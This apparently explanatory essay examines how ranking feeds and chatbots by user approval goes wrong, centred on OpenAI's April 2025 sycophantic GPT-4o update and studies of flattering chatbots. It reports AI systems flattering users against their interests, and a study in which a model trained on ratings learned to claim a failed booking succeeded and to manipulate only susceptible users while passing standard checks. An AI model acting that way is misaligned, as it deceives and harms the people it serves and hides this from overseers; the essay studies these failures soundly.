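They then used predicted answers about returning to rank videos in a 14-day A/B test. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The drop in those responses suggests that people preferred the new ranking. But the survey question asks people to predict the company's own metric. Someone who scrolls every night and regrets it could truthfully answer "very likely". Asking whether the video was worth their time would have revealed the regret, but a team interested in retention would drop that question.

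### Few answers, and answers that depend on the question

Platforms ask about only a tiny fraction of what people see, and many people don't reply. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for the missing replies by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of heavy and light users, and 80% of heavy users but only 40% of light users are satisfied. If heavy users answer 4% of surveys and light users 1%, the raw answers would show 72% satisfaction. Counting each light user's answer four times gives the correct figure of 60%. As with YouTube's surveys, the correction fails if people who skip the question differ from otherwise similar people who answer it.

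Few people use settings either. Most platforms in the 2024 workshop said that no more than a few percent of users use any ranking controls other than choosing whom to follow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on hiding the number of likes, which found that 0.72% of people turned the setting on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. The share of people hiding like counts depended heavily on the default, so neither figure alone measures how many want them hidden.

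The few who do use controls provide useful information. When Facebook added light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to a model of what people dislike, the share of people who called posts worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. However, some people report or block posts to hide them from others, so platforms limit how much weight any one person's feedback carries.

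Survey wording also affects the result. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales most answers are a 4 or a 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. A company that tries enough wordings can find one that supports a decision it has already made.

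### When a feed suits its user but harms others

Even when users answer honestly, each answer covers only what one person wants to see. Milli and colleagues found that a feed ranked by users' answers contained less hostility but might reinforce echo chambers, because people mainly rejected attacks on their own side.

Asking users what they want can also make a feed fairer. In the Facebook audit described in *The Inversion Problem*, users' answers showed much less racial bias than the News Feed's ranking did. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people favoured their own group when they chose in a hurry. A ranking that learns from quick taps will pass that favouritism on, and the friends whose posts it hides have no way to object. Slower answers help with bias that people don't endorse on reflection, but not with hostility they still endorse.

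One remedy is to rank posts by their approval from both political sides. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans want to see one post, while 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans want to see another. A feed built for a Democrat would rank the first post higher, but scoring each post by the lower of its two percentages would put the second ahead, with 50 against 10. Facebook found in 2020 that comments drawing reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality.

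One of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested was of this kind. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable. It had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party, and was the only one of the five that reduced time spent on X. But as in the earlier feed experiments, people were still writing their posts for the ordinary rankings.

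## The ChatGPT update that won its A/B test

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used these ratings in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users in an A/B test responded well to the new version. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also admitted to more serious problems, such as answers that fuelled people's anger or urged them to act on impulse.

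### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came a few days later, on 2 May, and described the training and the decision to launch.

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change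 had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified formula shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let w be the weight on user feedback:

score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × share of users who would approve

Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer has a main reward of 0.8 and pleases 50% of users, while a flattering answer has a main reward of 0.6 and pleases 90%. If the total score gives user approval a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w, the candid answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead. But if the company combines two such changes, w becomes 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give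 the real weights.

Before launching a model, OpenAI tested it on subjects such as maths and coding, and checked its safety, focusing mainly on malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with it, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran a small A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The April update did well on the automated tests and in the A/B test, but its behaviour felt slightly off to some of the expert testers. OpenAI launched it despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as "the wrong call".

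The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the New York Times added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions of the update and put a handful through A/B tests. A version the company called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become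 an important measure at OpenAI, though the company mentions only "usage patterns" in its own accounts.

The two sources also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Times reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the formal review, but the Times account makes the launch look more like a decision to overrule people who had identified the problem than an oversight.

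OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. The Times identifies that version as GG, an update from late March, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the last couple of updates, including GG, "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. An A/B test that compares a new version with one that already flatters people can show only which of the two they like more.

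The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the problems that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe from the spring and summer. But the cases show how serious the harm can be when a chatbot agrees with someone who is delusional or suicidal, and they would barely change an average rating from all users.

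### Approval as a reward and as a test

OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training to help shape the model's answers, then used them again, with other measures, to decide whether the update was good enough to release.

OpenAI used the same kind of rating to train the model and to test it, which made the test a weak check. Goodhart's law applies to what people say as well as to what they do, so a model trained to earn approval should do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are any better. Even without the ratings in training, the candidates would still have differed in how much they flattered people, and an A/B test judged by approval would still have favoured the more flattering ones. A separate test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, even with the ratings kept in training.

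Many of the companies in earlier sections had a warning because their measures disagreed. For example, Facebook's users clicked on clickbait but told surveyors they preferred informative headlines. At OpenAI, users favoured the same version in their stated preferences (thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices) and, according to the Times, in their behaviour (daily returns).

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer just after reading it. That works well for a question about fixing a line of code, because the user can run the code before rating the answer. Someone who asks whether to leave a job has to rate the advice long before finding out if it was good. Because they don't know the answer themselves, they may judge the advice by how confident or sympathetic it sounds. YouTube's surveys have a similar weakness, but a viewer has at least finished the video.

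The A/B test may also have been right about what most people liked. The Times describes those who objected to HH as OpenAI's "most vocal" users, and people who complain online, like people who press a feedback button, are not a random sample. The complaints show that the flattery was obvious and that many people disliked it, but not that most users did.

### How people judge a flattering chatbot

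Experiments since then have tested whether people approve of flattery that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The researchers report that the models' rate was 48% higher on average. They probably mean percentage points, since they label the figures in their chart as differences from the human rate. That would put the models at 87%.

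They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes a post by someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

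In one of the experiments that followed, 800 Americans discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other instructed to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

| Outcome | Flattering version compared with critical version |
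|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

A company that compared these versions by quality ratings, trust or intended use would choose the flattering one on any of the three measures. In other experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute, neither a friendly tone nor being told that the advice came from a person instead of an AI significantly changed how they judged their own conduct. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest, so many apparently did not notice that it was taking their side.

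Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. So some of the gap could come from people disliking a chatbot that told them they were wrong, or from criticism making them more willing to apologise. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised or used the chatbot again.

### Three weeks of flattery

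In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. They used a second pass of the model to remove validating language from the neutral version's answers. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

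People consistently found the flattering version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also felt more understood, and this difference grew over time. A three-week A/B test in which people rated each conversation would therefore have favoured the flattering version throughout.

But people with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of people with the other chatbots. The drop is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so ordinary use might have less effect.

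In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer that asked only which chatbot people preferred would not learn that they were choosing companionship more than advice. The other 45.4% chose one of the other two versions, so any single default will disappoint many people.

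### Models that learn whom to manipulate

These experiments used instructions to make a chatbot flatter people. Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model learns when user ratings are its reward. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the Meta model towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

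In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it mentioned the error. With training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The simulated users approved because they had not yet found out that they had no ticket.

In another scenario, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and those users' background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

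Suppose manipulation raises approval among the 2% of users who are susceptible to it from 40% to 90%, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which would appear as an improvement in an A/B test. Staff who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call some of the scenarios unrealistic. Their results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen with real people and a current model. The manipulation may also be hard to detect, since the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in others the chatbot learned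 subtler forms of manipulation.

### What real thumbs ratings reward

Ratings from real users follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, led the study. The researchers used an automated classifier, so that they did not have to read private conversations. It identified conversations that could lead people to believe something false, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, for example by asking for the exact words to send to a partner.

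Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. The share was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's words, which they often regretted, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". It was above average when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still held it.

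Ratings therefore reflect harm only after the user has noticed it and returned to the same conversation. Most bad advice will not meet both conditions. The data are also limited because few people rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Severe cases were also rare in Claude's ordinary traffic, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

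The researchers also tested a preference model, which companies train to predict human judgements and then use to score answers. Theirs had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They took 360 invented prompts designed to draw out risky answers, had Claude generate up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. Users' ratings suggested that the model would favour risky replies, but their share did not change much, so the model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

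### New launch rules, and complaints about a colder ChatGPT

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, it had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with advice whose results people eventually see, but participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study still rated the flattering version higher after three weeks.

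In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated people less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users said GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, many made the same complaint in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. By October OpenAI was letting people choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that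 an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. A company can meet a target for daily users without flattery, since better answers also bring people back. But HH had raised daily returns, so a company with such a target needs another way to tell whether people are returning for better answers or for flattery. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more, but either way, heavy use is a poor sign of benefit.

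The complaints about GPT-5 deserve as much weight as the complaints about HH. For someone with few people to talk to, a warm chatbot may be worth having even if its advice is no better, and participants in the three-week study felt better after talking to one that supported them. People who miss a chatbot's warmth don't necessarily want it to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not by itself distort people's judgement, which suggests that a company could offer warmth without flattery. This may be difficult, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

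### Grading answers against written principles

Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for questions about relationships and 38% for questions about spirituality.

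Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user argued with it (18% versus 9%), and people argued with it most about relationships. Someone who complains that a chatbot is being unfair may have a good point or may just want a different answer. If the model treats every complaint as a correction, people can get it to agree by insisting.

To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which people push back about their relationships. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for its behaviour. Users' approval played no part in the grade. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and less often on other subjects too.

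Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The graders were also Claude models, which may share blind spots with the models they graded. Under this method, the company decides what counts as a good answer instead of users, which raises the same worry about paternalism as overruling what people click on.

A grader's score or a thumbs-up can't show whether the advice worked. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they ask Claude for guidance, to learn what they did and how it turned out.
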